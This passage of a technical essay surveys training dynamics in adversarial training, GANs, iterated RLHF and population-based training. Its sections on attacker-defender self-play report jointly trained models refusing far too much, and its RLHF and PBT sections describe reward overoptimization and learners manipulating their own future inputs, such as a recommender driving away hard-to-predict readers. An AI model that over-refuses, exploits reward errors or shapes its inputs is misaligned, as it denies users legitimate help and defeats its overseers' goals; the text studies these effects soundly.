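Robey and colleagues therefore have the attacker maximize the margin by which a wrong label beats the correct one, while the defender minimizes cross-entropy on the resulting images. They report about as much robustness as standard adversarial training methods on CIFAR-10, without the late decline in robustness on new images that those methods often show. The defender's loss is still a fixed function of θ if engineers recompute the attack for every model. But the attack no longer maximizes that loss, so Danskin's theorem doesn't guarantee that the gradient computed with the attack held fixed is the loss's true gradient.

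Computing attacks takes a long time, so some methods reuse them. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) replays each batch of images several times and updates both the weights and the perturbations each time. In one of its tests, accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack rose from 15% with two replays to 26% with eight, and was 25% with ten. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 69% with two replays to 59% with ten. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) uses the same method.

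This method starts each new batch from the perturbations left over from the previous one. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2019) points out that these may not suit the new images. Because the perturbations carry over, the update also depends on earlier batches and not only on the current weights, as it does in some methods of choosing prompts that keep running estimates.

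Batches may also cause cycles. *AT-Field* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the training images as players in a game. It proves that images in different batches can form a game without a potential, in which gradient descent cycles, and reports better accuracy and robustness after grouping such images into the same batch. The average worst-case loss over all the images still ranks the models, so the problem is with gradient descent's steps rather than the objective.

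### Generative adversarial networks

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced a way to train a network to produce, for example, realistic images of faces. The generator G turns random noise z into an output G(z). The discriminator D receives either a real example or one of these outputs, and estimates the probability that it is real. Its parameters change to raise

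V(D, G) = average of ln D(x) over real data + average of ln(1 − D(G(z))) over noise,

and the generator's parameters change to lower it.

Let p(x) be the probability of x in the real data and q(x) its probability under the generator. For a fixed generator, the best discriminator is

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

Substituting this into V gives −ln 4 + 2·JSD(p, q). JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ and is zero only when they are identical. To compute it, we average p and q to get a mixture, then average how far each is from that mixture. If the discriminator is always optimal, the generator therefore has a fixed objective, which it minimizes by matching the data distribution.

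Suppose the real data are tosses of a fair coin and the generator always produces heads. The best discriminator gives heads a 1/3 probability of being real and tails a probability of 1, since only the real data contain tails. The divergence is about 0.22. If the discriminator is then frozen, the generator does best by producing only tails, which leaves the divergence at 0.22. Once the discriminator is retrained, producing only heads is best again, so the generator can keep switching between the two. Small generator steps, each taken against a freshly optimized discriminator, would have led to an even mix. Goodfellow and colleagues warn of a similar danger, that a generator trained for too long without updating the discriminator collapses onto a few outputs.

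The incumbent generator affects the comparison only through the discriminator's estimates. If the generator produces coin flips, its share of heads is enough to describe this feedback, but the feedback isn't monotone, because a surplus of either side favours the other. An image generator can produce too many or too few of each kind of image, so the feedback can have many dimensions.

Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the generator's distribution converges to the data distribution if both networks have enough capacity, the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step, and the generator's distribution changes by small improvements. Their experiments didn't meet the second condition, because training the discriminator to completion would have taken too much computation and, with limited data, would have made it overfit. They instead alternated one discriminator step with one generator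 step, and relied on the generator changing slowly enough for the discriminator to stay near its optimum.

If the discriminator isn't optimal for the current generator, V is lower than its value at the optimum. The generator then minimizes only a lower bound on the divergence, as *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) explains, and lowering that bound may not lower the divergence. In the extreme case, the discriminator outputs 1/2 for every input, and V is −ln 4 whatever the generator does.

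Engineers often change the generator's objective too. Early in training, the discriminator easily rejects the generator's outputs, so ln(1 − D(G(z))) is nearly flat and gives a weak gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues suggest training the generator to maximize ln D(G(z)) instead. This objective has the same fixed point and gives a stronger gradient, but the two networks no longer optimize the same function in opposite directions, so the derivation of the Jensen-Shannon result doesn't apply.

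### One game at different speeds

The game V = xy isolates the effect of speed. One player controls x and wants V to be small, and the other controls y and wants it to be large. The slope of V in x is y, and its slope in y is x. If both players take a gradient step of size 0.1 at the same time, x becomes x − 0.1y and y becomes y + 0.1x, and

(x − 0.1y)² + (y + 0.1x)² = 1.01(x² + y²).

If the players update simultaneously, x² + y² grows by 1% per step, or about 2.7-fold in 100 steps, so they spiral away from the equilibrium at (0, 0). If they take turns, so that y responds to the new x, x² + y² − 0.1xy stays constant and they move around an oval forever. If both move continuously at equal speed, they move in a circle around the equilibrium. In all three cases, x keeps swinging between positive and negative, so it doesn't steadily lower any function of x alone.

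Now suppose that y must stay between −1 and 1, and that the player who controls it chooses the best response before each move by x. Then y is 1 when x is positive and −1 when x is negative, so V equals |x|, which the player who controls x minimizes. If instead x is limited to this range and its player always chooses the best response first, V equals −|y|, which the other player maximizes. The payoffs are the same throughout, but the players' relative speeds determine whether either of them minimizes or maximizes a quantity, and which one does.

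Real training lies somewhere in between. Suppose both players move continuously, y must stay between −1 and 1, and y moves 100 times as fast as x. If x starts far above zero, y rises to 1 and stays there while x falls steadily, just as if x were minimizing |x|. But y takes time to reverse after x passes zero, so x ends up swinging between −0.1 and 0.1. In general, if y is R times as fast as x, the swings reach 1/√R on either side of zero. Minimizing |x| therefore describes the approach to zero well but not the swings that follow, and the description becomes more accurate as y gets faster. Without the limits on y, making y faster only stretches the circle into an ellipse, because y has no best response to settle on.

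Adaptive dynamics separates fast and slow changes in a similar way. It assumes that mutations are so rare that population sizes and other conditions settle before the next mutant appears. The environment is then a function of the incumbent's trait, just as the best-responding y is a function of x. The comparison with training is an extrapolation. A settled environment makes invasion fitness well defined, but it doesn't by itself create an optimization principle. In self-play on the disc game, the opponent is always an up-to-date copy of the learner, and the learner still goes round in a circle. In robust training, the environment also settles at the point that is worst for the learner, measured by the learner's own loss. Danskin's theorem requires this condition to equate the slope in a frozen environment with the slope of a single function.

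### Circling, recurrence and repairs

The gradient test checks whether the Jacobian of the updates is symmetric. In *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games*, Balduzzi, Racanière and colleagues (2018) split the Jacobian into a symmetric part, which is half the sum of the Jacobian and its transpose, and an antisymmetric part, which is half their difference. If the antisymmetric part is zero everywhere, the game is a potential game, and the players' separate gradient steps together descend a single function. If the symmetric part is zero everywhere, they call the game Hamiltonian, after the equations that describe a planet's orbit. Most games have both parts. The split resembles the division of payoffs into transitive and cyclic parts, but it applies to the updates.

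In a Hamiltonian game, players that follow their gradients continuously conserve half the squared length of the combined gradient. For V = xy this quantity is (x² + y²)/2, so the players circle the origin. A zero-sum game need not be Hamiltonian. Balduzzi and colleagues give an example in which one player chooses x to lower x² + y² and the other chooses y to raise it. Neither player's choice affects the other's gradient, so x goes to zero, y grows without bound, and both moves descend the function x² − y².

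Learning rules other than plain gradient steps can also circle. *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning* (Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2017) studies a large family of learning rules in zero-sum games whose equilibrium gives every strategy some probability. It proves that almost every path returns arbitrarily close to its starting point infinitely often, even if the players use different members of the family. These rules therefore fail the climbing test, at least in continuous time, for much the same reason as updates that follow a closed loop.

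When players circle an equilibrium, their average position may still be the equilibrium, as it is in V = xy, where the average is (0, 0). This also holds for a broad class of learning rules in fixed zero-sum games. *Online Learning in Periodic Zero-Sum Games* (Fiez, Sim and colleagues, 2021) studies games whose payoffs change in a repeating pattern, as with seasonal demand, while the equilibrium stays the same. The paths still return near their starting points, but their averages may differ from the equilibrium.

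Training can also settle down without reaching a solution. Hsieh, Mertikopoulos and Cevher (2020) proved in *The limits of min-max optimization algorithms* that many standard algorithms can be drawn, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, to a set that contains no stationary point of the game. Their examples have only two parameters and payoffs almost as simple as xy. An engineer who saw the parameters stay within a small region might wrongly conclude that they were close to an equilibrium.

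Several methods stop the circling. Symplectic gradient adjustment, proposed by Balduzzi and colleagues, adds a correction computed from the antisymmetric part of the Jacobian. In the game V = xy, the correction pulls both players straight towards the origin. With steps of size 0.1 and a correction as long as the original gradient, x becomes 0.9x − 0.1y and y becomes 0.9y + 0.1x, so x² + y² shrinks by 18% per step instead of growing by 1%. In a small test with a generative adversarial network, ordinary simultaneous steps failed completely, while the adjusted steps converged quickly.

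This repair doesn't give the generator an objective. The quantity that shrinks measures how far the two players are from balance, and it depends on both players' parameters. It can't rank two values of x because its value at each x also depends on y. Even in a Hamiltonian game, the conserved quantity only helps locate where the players' parameters would stop changing. Balduzzi and colleagues note that without a single objective there is no general way to measure progress, and that an automatic score for image quality can't replace looking at the images.

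### Attackers and defenders that learn together

Developers want language models to refuse dangerous requests, even those worded to get around the models' training. Engineers commonly work in rounds, collecting prompts that defeat the current model and then training it to refuse them. This is close to alternating best responses, with the attack held fixed during each round.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) instead train an attacker model and a defender model jointly by reinforcement learning, so that each adapts to the other. The game is non-zero-sum, and the rewards come from comparing pairs of outputs rather than scoring each output separately. The researchers report a better trade-off between safety and usefulness. This setup doesn't guarantee that the attacker stays close to a best response, so we can't assume that the defender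 is minimizing a worst-case loss.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) compares training an attacker and a defender together with training only one of them. When only the defender learned, from a fixed set of attacks, it quickly became almost perfectly harmless on those attacks and won more comparisons on refusals than the jointly trained defender. But it did badly on benchmarks that differed from its training data. Training on a fixed set of attacks raised a fixed objective, but it was the wrong objective for resisting new attacks.

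When only the attacker learned, it kept succeeding against the fixed defender, but only about 60% of its rewritten prompts stayed faithful to the original request. With joint training, the defender started out worse, then improved as the attacker's success rate fell. A falling success rate alone can mean a stronger defender or a weaker attacker. The outside benchmarks are more useful evidence, and the jointly trained models were substantially more robust on them. Engineers could also apply the ranking test by saving copies of both models throughout training and playing every attacker against every defender.

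Besides changing robustness to attacks, joint training made some Llama 3.1 models refuse far too much, with compliance scores of 0.53 and 0.47 for two versions. Letting the models reason in text hidden from the opponent raised these scores to 0.94 and 0.81 without reducing safety, though the benefit varied between model families.

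## What happens when the reward model is retrained on the policy's outputs?

An attacker that learns alongside a defender changes the prompts that the defender faces. In iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the current policy helps to set the reward function itself. Engineers repeat four steps:

1. They sample pairs of responses from the current policy.
2. Raters choose the better response in each pair.
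3. Engineers fit a reward model to these choices.
4. They train the policy to earn a high reward from this model, then return to step 1.

Step 3 usually relies on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that each response y has a score r(y), and that raters prefer y to y′ with probability

P(y beats y′) = 1/(1 + e^(r(y′) − r(y))).

This is the same formula as in Elo chess ratings. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. For example, if raters prefer one response to another 90% of the time, a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, between their scores reproduces that rate.

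Within a round, the reward model is fixed, so the policy's expected reward is an optimization principle. In the next round, a new reward model judges the candidates, and it depends on the policy that supplied the comparisons. The incumbent can therefore affect the ranking through as many numbers as the reward model can vary in. With three possible responses to a prompt, there are two such numbers, because adding the same constant to all three scores changes nothing. With a thousand responses there could be 999. Whether this feedback rules out an optimization principle depends on the raters. (RLHF researchers don't put the question this way, so applying the biologists' test here is an extrapolation.)

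### Raters with fixed, consistent preferences

Suppose first that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, with latent scores that never change. With unlimited data, the fitted scores then match the latent ones, up to a constant, for every response the policy produces, however rarely. The expected latent reward is therefore an optimization principle, and the feedback dimension is one.

When data is limited, the reward model still depends on the current policy, because it is most accurate on responses like those it was trained on. Training moves the policy towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. Past some point, the score keeps rising while true quality falls, which researchers call reward overoptimization. Retraining the reward model on new comparisons can correct this, because the comparisons cover the outputs it misjudged.

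In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested how well the correction works, using instructions from the AlpacaFarm dataset. A "gold" reward model with 7 billion parameters replaced human raters. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the reward models trained on the gold model's choices had 70 or 160 million. In each round, they collected comparisons on 1,000 instructions and then trained the policy for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, with eight random seeds for every method except one, which had four.

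The best method was to fit the reward model to the comparisons from all rounds so far and restart the policy from its original version each time. Using only the latest comparisons, or a sample of constant size from all rounds, was less effective but still much better than stopping after one round. After one round, the gold score fell below zero once training had moved the policy far enough from its starting point, but after four rounds it stayed positive with all three ways of choosing the data.

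Combining the reward models instead of the data helped less. With the smaller reward models, averaging their scores or their weights did no better than using the latest one. With the larger ones, averaging the scores and using the lowest score from any of the reward models each came close to the best recipe by the fourth round.

Starting each round from the previous round's policy worked badly. Once a policy had exploited the reward model's errors, further training didn't correct it, and the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting from a blend of the previous policy and an earlier starting point gave steady improvement, but didn't fix the worst runs.

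The gains faded after three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after four rounds with every method. Average scores partly obscure this overoptimization. When Wolf and colleagues compared the whole distribution of scores, the small and gold reward models diverged again as the policy moved far from its starting point.

These results fit the idea that feedback affects only the estimation error, but the experiment could not have revealed a worse problem. The gold model gives each response a single score, so its preferences can't cycle. Its scores also stay fixed, so comparisons from the first round remain valid in the fourth, which probably helps explain why pooling comparisons across rounds worked best.

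Restarting from the original policy has another advantage if training penalizes moves away from a reference policy, as GRPO does. If the reference is always the original policy, the latent reward minus the penalty is a fixed objective. If the reference is the incumbent, the penalty applies to a candidate but not to the incumbent, so when two policies have nearly equal rewards, whichever one is the incumbent can score higher.

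Raters could have a consistent ranking even if their preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proved that in such cases the fitted scores depend on which policy supplied the data. Suppose raters' preferences match the contest that Elo misordered, in which A beats both B and C 55% of the time and B beats C 95% of the time. If the policy produces mostly C, the reward model scores B far above A, because B beats C far more often than A does. Once the policy produces mostly B, the next reward model scores A highest, and the policy moves to A and stays there.

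Retraining succeeds in this example because nearly all the data involve the incumbent response. The gap between another response's score and the incumbent's then depends only on how often raters prefer that response to the incumbent. Most raters therefore prefer any response that outscores the incumbent, so if majority preferences are transitive, every replacement moves up the same majority ranking.

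However, an order over responses doesn't guarantee a consistent order over policies by head-to-head wins, because a policy produces a mixture of responses. Munos and colleagues give an example in which responses are numbers and the higher number always wins. One policy produces 2, 4 or 9 with equal probability, a second produces 1, 6 or 8, and a third produces 3, 5 or 7. The first beats the second five times out of nine, the second beats the third equally often, and the third beats the first equally often. Winning head to head therefore can't be an optimization principle for policies, even when raters agree about every pair of responses. Expected score can be one. If each response's score is its number, these three policies tie with an expected score of 5.

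### Preferences that cycle

Now suppose that raters prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 90% of the time. No set of scores can reproduce all three preferences, so the fit depends on which comparisons are common. If the policy produces A 90% of the time and B and C 5% each, B and C are rarely compared with each other, so getting that preference wrong barely affects the fit. The best-fitting scores are about 1.75 for C, 0 for A and −1.75 for B. With these scores, the reward model predicts that raters will prefer C to B 97% of the time, when they actually prefer B 90% of the time.

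Training on these scores shifts the policy to C. The table shows what happens if each new policy again produces its main response 90% of the time and the engineers use only the latest comparisons.

| Main response of current policy | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Main response of next policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1.75 | 1.75 | C |
| C | −1.75 | 1.75 | 0 | B |
| B | 1.75 | 0 | −1.75 | A |

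Each policy beats the one before it, and after three rounds the policy is back where it started, so there is no optimization principle.

The loop can even miss a response that raters prefer to all the others. Suppose raters prefer a response D to each of A, B and C 60% of the time. If nearly all the data involve A, the reward model scores C at about 2.2 and D at only about 0.4, because raters prefer C to A by a wider margin. With each retraining, a policy that maximizes the score moves to C, then B, then back to A, and never chooses D.

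Pooling the comparisons from all rounds slows the cycle. Without D, a policy that starts at A still moves to C after the first round, but then stays at C for two rounds and at B for three before it returns to A. As comparisons of all three pairs accumulate, the fitted scores tend to get closer, and they are equal if all the pairs are equally common. With D included, a pool with equal numbers of each pair would give D the highest score, because D wins 60% of its comparisons and each of the others wins about 47%.

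Pooling isn't always an improvement. In the example with percentages of 55 and 95, an even pool brings back the Elo error of ranking B above A. Pooling also makes the next reward model depend on all the earlier policies.

The pooled loop resembles fictitious play, in which each player plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past strategies. Munos and colleagues note that this average converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games, although the latest strategy may keep changing.

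### How often do judges' preferences cycle?

Majority preferences can form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle, even when each rater is consistent. Suppose three raters rank the responses in the orders A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that a reward model can represent majority preferences if and only if they contain no Condorcet cycle. It also proves that with at least three raters, the probability of a cycle rapidly approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. The second proof assumes that each rater's ranking is random, though some rankings may be more likely than others. This assumption may suit matters of taste, but raters probably agree much more when they compare correct answers with wrong ones.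 A cycle somewhere among many responses is also less of a problem than one among the best, since the policy will usually stop producing poor responses during training.

Most of the recent measurements concern language models used as judges, often in place of human raters. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested two such judges on the outputs of several sets of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were intransitive on 4% to 8% of instructions, with the highest rate for three models of similar quality. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were intransitive on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% expected if a judge chose at random between each pair.

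When Xu and colleagues averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 models. But a reward model scores responses to individual prompts, so the figures for single instructions matter more here. Part of the intransitivity came from a bias towards responses in one position, which engineers can reduce by presenting each pair in both orders.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, had four judges compare eight summaries of each of 30 documents. For coherence, only 0.8% to 4.1% of triples formed cycles. Yet between a third and two thirds of documents had at least one cycle, depending on the judge and which of the four criteria was used. Both results are possible because eight summaries make 56 triples, so a single cycle is 1.8% of a document's triples. In the worst case, 17 of one judge's 56 triples for a document were cyclic, close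 to the maximum of 20 for eight items. Reordering the summaries to contradict as few of the judges' choices as possible didn't consistently improve agreement with human rankings, and Gupta and Kumar conclude that most of the violations are sparse noise.

Random errors average out as comparisons accumulate, but a genuine, stable cycle in the preferences keeps the policy moving in circles. *Voting with the Graph* (2025) describes a way to filter out cyclic judgments before training, but warns that the filter may remove valid preferences if the cycle is real, for example when one response is more accurate and another more creative.

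Some evidence suggests that noise around a single score isn't the whole explanation. In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) had language models decide which of two people should get priority for housing services or emergency care. In data simulated from the Bradley-Terry model, judgments became more consistent as the number of people grew, but the consistency of the language models' judgments levelled off. They also point out that a judge could have no cycles and still be useless, for example by choosing a new random order every time.

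According to their summary of earlier studies, intransitivity is common and is worse in weaker judges. The judges in these experiments are weaker than today's best models, so current rates may be lower. But as a policy improves, its responses may become closer in quality, and GPT-4-Turbo was least consistent when comparing responses of similar quality. Munos and colleagues leave open the much older question of whether individual people have intransitive preferences. Their case for dropping the single score doesn't depend on the answer, because disagreement between people with consistent preferences is enough to support it.

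### Replacing the score with a game

Munos and colleagues propose Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a preference model to predict how often raters prefer one response to another. In the ideal case of unlimited data and a perfect fit, the prediction for a pair doesn't depend on which policy produced the responses. New comparisons then make the model more accurate without changing what it is trained to predict, so engineers don't need to discard it after each round.

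This makes the game fixed, but the policy still needs an opponent. The goal is a policy that wins at least half the time against any other, which is a Nash equilibrium. Such a policy always exists if policies can choose among responses at random. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives two other names for it, the von Neumann winner and the maximal lottery. For the three responses in the cycle, this policy chooses each one a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors.

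The equilibrium maximizes the policy's win rate against its strongest possible opponent. This worst-case win rate is 50% for the even mix and 10% for always answering A. As with the worst-case loss in robust training, a fixed function describes the goal, but here it can't determine which policy beats which, because always answering B also has a worst-case win rate of 10%, and A beats B.

Mixing responses can also represent divided opinion better than a single score. Munos and colleagues describe three groups of raters of nearly equal size whose combined preferences form a cycle. A tiny change in the groups' sizes makes a reward-trained policy switch from always giving one response to always giving another, while the equilibrium hardly changes. Liu and colleagues proved that, without ties or a penalty for leaving the reference policy, the equilibrium mixes several responses exactly when no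 single response beats all the others by majority.

Self-play can be hard to bring to the equilibrium because it can circle it. *Direct Nash Optimization* (2024) cites a proof that in one such method, self-play preference optimization, the average of all past policies approximates the equilibrium. But storing many copies of a large language model takes a lot of storage, so researchers want the latest policy to converge. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) presents a method with this aim, which takes a trial step and uses the gradient at that point for the actual update.

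Munos and colleagues' algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the policy against a blend of itself and a reference policy. A penalty of strength τ for moving away from the reference gives the game a unique equilibrium. After T updates, the policy's distance from this equilibrium is at most 8/(τ²(T + 1)), using a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. With τ = 0.1, guaranteeing a distance of 0.01 takes about 80,000 updates. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every response, which a language model doesn't do. The distance also can't be used as a score during training, because calculating it requires knowing the equilibrium.

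In a text summarization test judged by the language model PaLM 2, one version of Nash-MD beat every other policy. It won 60% of the time against the policy trained with a reward model, though Munos and colleagues warn that this comparison wasn't fair. Three of the other policies beat one another in a cycle, but two of the three wins were by 50.1% to 49.9%, too close to distinguish from ties.

A preference model that takes two responses at once must be run about K² times to compare K responses with each other. The general preference model avoids this by assigning each response a vector and computing every pairwise preference from the vectors. With two coordinates, this model is the disc game, and Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* that it can't represent both a cycle and a response that beats every member of the cycle. On the disc, a response beats only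 those on one side of the line through itself and the centre, but a cycle surrounds the centre, so some of its members are not on that side. More coordinates help, but for any fixed number of them, there are still cycles for which the model can't represent a response that beats every member.

Their hybrid reward-cyclic model adds a Bradley-Terry score to the vectors:

s(y, y′) = r(y) − r(y′) + vᵀWv′.

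Here v and v′ are the vectors for the two responses, and the matrix W makes the last term change sign when the responses are swapped. This is the transitive-cyclic split of Balduzzi and colleagues. A response can now beat every response in a cycle if its r is high enough. On artificial data with one dominant response and a cycle of three, the hybrid identified the dominant response sooner than a four-coordinate general preference model and was more accurate by the end.

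The improvement on realistic data was small. On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the hybrid scored 57.6% with a 2-billion-parameter base model, compared with 56.4% for the best general preference model and 55.9% for Bradley-Terry. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the hybrid scored 71.0% and the other two both scored 70.1%. Removing a constraint the theory relies on raised one version of the larger hybrid from 70.7% to 71.3%, so differences of this size are weak evidence that real preferences cycle.

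The two parts of the trained model aren't cleanly separated either. The theory requires the vectors to average to zero, but in one trained model the vectors, each of length 1, averaged about (0.13, −0.51). Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the cyclic part may therefore have captured some of the ranking.

They also used the hybrid to train policies by self-play, with no weight on the cyclic part in the first round and more in later rounds. In Arena-Hard comparisons judged by GPT-4-Turbo, the policy trained with the smaller hybrid model won 46.8%, against 42.1% with a general preference model and 40.9% with Bradley-Terry, both of similar size and under ordinary self-play. The method seems useful, but it's unclear from these results how much of the gain came from representing cycles and how much from a better estimate of the ranking.

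### Raters whose standards shift

Even a perfect preference model goes out of date if the raters' preferences change. A rater who has read hundreds of detailed answers may come to expect detail or tire of it. Wolf and colleagues' gold model couldn't change this way, so these examples are invented.

Suppose raters choose whichever answer is closer to their ideal level of detail, and this ideal is 3 + m/2, where m is the current policy's level. Their preferences are transitive at every moment. A policy at level 2 creates an ideal of 4, a policy at 4 creates an ideal of 5, and the loop approaches 6, where the policy's level equals the ideal. There is still no optimization principle, because the raters' preference between 5 and 7 depends on the current policy. They prefer 5 when the current policy is at 5, since the ideal is then 5.5, and 7 when it is at 7, since the ideal is then 6.5.

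Other reactions can keep the loop from settling. If raters always want slightly more detail than they are used to, with an ideal of m + 1, the level rises forever. If they want less detail after seeing a lot and more after seeing little, with an ideal of 12 − m, a policy that starts at 2 alternates between 2 and 10, like the café's forecast.

Wolf and colleagues point out that iterated RLHF is a case of performative prediction, in which a model's predictions influence the data it is later trained on. They consider a reward model stable if training a policy on it and then refitting it to the policy's outputs gives the same reward model. A known theorem guarantees convergence to a stable model under certain conditions, including that a small change in the reward model causes only a small change in the policy's outputs. Wolf and colleagues warn that policy training generally violates this condition,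 even when raters' standards stay fixed. Shifting standards can also turn a small change in one round into a large change in the next.

Pooling comparisons across rounds could help if the raters' reactions keep reversing. In the example that alternates between 2 and 10, a reward model that averaged the ideals from the first two rounds would put the policy at 6, where it would stay. But if raters have changed their standards permanently, the old comparisons keep the policy close to the old standards, and engineers would do better to discard them.

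## Do populations of models climb a common scale?

Iterated RLHF trains one policy at a time. Other methods train dozens of models side by side and replace the worse ones with copies of the better ones, much like natural selection. The models share a scale by construction if they compete for a high score on an outside metric, but they may not if they compete by beating each other.

### Copying the better networks

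Gradient descent doesn't adjust its own settings, such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. Engineers call these settings hyperparameters, and usually tune them by training many networks from start to finish. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, proposed tuning them during a single run. A typical version of their method, population-based training (PBT), repeats four steps:

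1. Train a few dozen networks in parallel by gradient descent, each with its own hyperparameters.
2. After a set number of steps, score every network on the same metric Q, such as accuracy on examples kept out of training.
3. Overwrite each network in the bottom 20% with the weights and hyperparameters of a random network from the top 20%.
4. Multiply each copied hyperparameter by 0.8 or 1.2, chosen at random, and resume training.

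In a toy example, Q is 1.2 − (x² + y²), but one network can only climb a substitute that ignores y, and the other can only climb one that ignores x. Starting from (0.9, 0.9), each network brings one coordinate to zero, leaves the other at 0.9, and gets stuck with Q at about 0.4. If the weaker network copies the stronger one every four steps and then slightly changes its direction, they reach the maximum of 1.2, with most of the improvement coming from the copying.

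PBT averaged 106% of human performance on 15 levels of the video-game environment DeepMind Lab, compared with 93% for the same number of networks with random hyperparameters and no copying. The gain was small in English-to-German translation, where engineers had already tuned the baseline heavily.

Apart from noise in the scores, Q is an optimization principle for the copying step. The other networks affect only how high a network must score to avoid being replaced, so the feedback has one dimension. This is true even for generative adversarial networks, whose generator and discriminator share no objective. Jaderberg and colleagues treated each generator and its discriminator as one member of the population, and copied the pairs that did best on an automatic score for image quality. A second version of that score reached 6.89 with copying, compared with 6.45 for the best pair without it.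 The gradient steps inside a pair need not raise the score, but the copying always favours higher-scoring pairs.

### Why selection can favour fast starters

The network with the highest Q partway through training may not be the one that would finish highest. Lowering the learning rate usually improves accuracy immediately, but the best schedules keep the rate high for much of the run. For example, a network with a high learning rate might have 60% accuracy halfway through training and would finish at 77%, while one with a low rate might have 65% at the same point and would finish at 72%. Selecting for accuracy at the halfway point would remove the network with the high rate.

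*Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (Dalibard and Jaderberg, 2021) measured how much this greediness reduces accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. Networks classified 71.7% of test images correctly when trained with the learning-rate schedules PBT found, and 76.6% when trained with a hand-tuned schedule.

We can also treat the hyperparameters as the trait under selection, although the researchers don't describe PBT this way. The weights a learning rate inherits are then part of its environment, and earlier learning rates shaped those weights. In the translation task, PBT's learning rate rose a thousandfold early in training and later declined. So no fixed function of the learning rate ranks learning rates throughout training, even though Q ranks weights consistently.

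Dalibard and Jaderberg's remedy divides the networks into groups. One group competes on Q as usual. For each network in the other groups, a separate worker copies the weights, continues training with the next group's hyperparameters, and records how fast Q improves. Networks that improve faster then replace those that improve more slowly. The method assumes that if two networks have similar scores and hyperparameters, the one improving faster will finish with the higher score. The schedules it found reached 76.5%.

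Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training*, consider that assumption quite strong and argue that the best proxy for long-term performance is long-term performance itself. They divide 32 reinforcement-learning agents into four groups and apply selection every million steps in the fastest group, but only every 50 million in the slowest. A faster group can copy both weights and hyperparameters from a better-performing agent in a slower group. Slower groups can copy only weights from faster ones, so a learning rate that fell too soon can't spread to them.

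Selecting less often in every group would be simpler, but poor agents would run for longer, and in the extreme PBT would become random search. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (Chebykin, Alderliesten and Bosman, 2025) starts with short intervals between selections and, when progress stalls, restarts with longer ones, keeping part of what the weights have learned. Averaged over eight tasks, this method matched or beat five earlier variants. All these variants keep Q as the measure of success and change how, or how often, it affects the copying.

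### When selection favours what the loss penalizes

Copying can also reverse the direction of training. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can change their own future inputs. For instance, a news recommender can become more accurate by predicting its readers better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict.

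One of their tests is a prisoner's dilemma that a learner plays against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers the reward by 1/2 at the current step and raises it by 1 at the next. The test also subtracts a constant from every reward, so a learner that always cooperates earns 0 per step and one that always defects earns −1/2. The learning algorithm, REINFORCE with a discount factor of zero, credits each move only with the reward at that step. The credit for cooperating therefore includes the immediate loss but not the later gain, and learners trained with REINFORCE alone almost always learned to defect.

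Krueger and colleagues then added PBT, supposedly only to tune the learning rate. Their metric was the reward at the last step before each round of copying. Large populations now often learned to cooperate, and more frequent copying also made cooperation more common.

A short calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why the inner algorithm and PBT push the probability of cooperating, p, in opposite directions even though the reward function is the same. If the previous move is fixed, raising p only lowers the immediate reward, so −p is an optimization principle for the inner algorithm. But PBT compares learners whose rewards also depend on their own previous moves. A learner with a constant p earns (p − 1)/2 per step on average, so p is the optimization principle for the copying. The café's forecasts differed in a similar way depending on whether a candidate faced the incumbent's queue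 or its own.

The supervised test has the same structure. A learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so predicting zero for both minimizes the expected error at that step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other becomes exactly zero at the next step. This adds more than 0.25 to the expected squared error now but removes the other number's variance from the next step's error. Ordinary gradient descent kept both predictions near zero, but large PBT populations often moved towards the prediction that made the next step easier.

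PBT produced cooperation even when copying followed every step, probably because a learner that cooperates now is likely to have cooperated one step earlier and to be collecting the benefit. When Krueger and colleagues replaced PBT with an outer loop that maximized the total reward over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step. Even without a population or any other outer loop, Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, ended up cooperating 80–90% of the time in three of five runs with a discount factor of zero.

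To prevent this, Krueger and colleagues rotated the learners through separate copies of the environment. The benefit of cooperating then goes to whichever learner comes next, so cooperators no longer outscore their rivals. Cooperation fell nearly to the level seen without PBT, except in some small populations with short intervals, where it still reached 20%.
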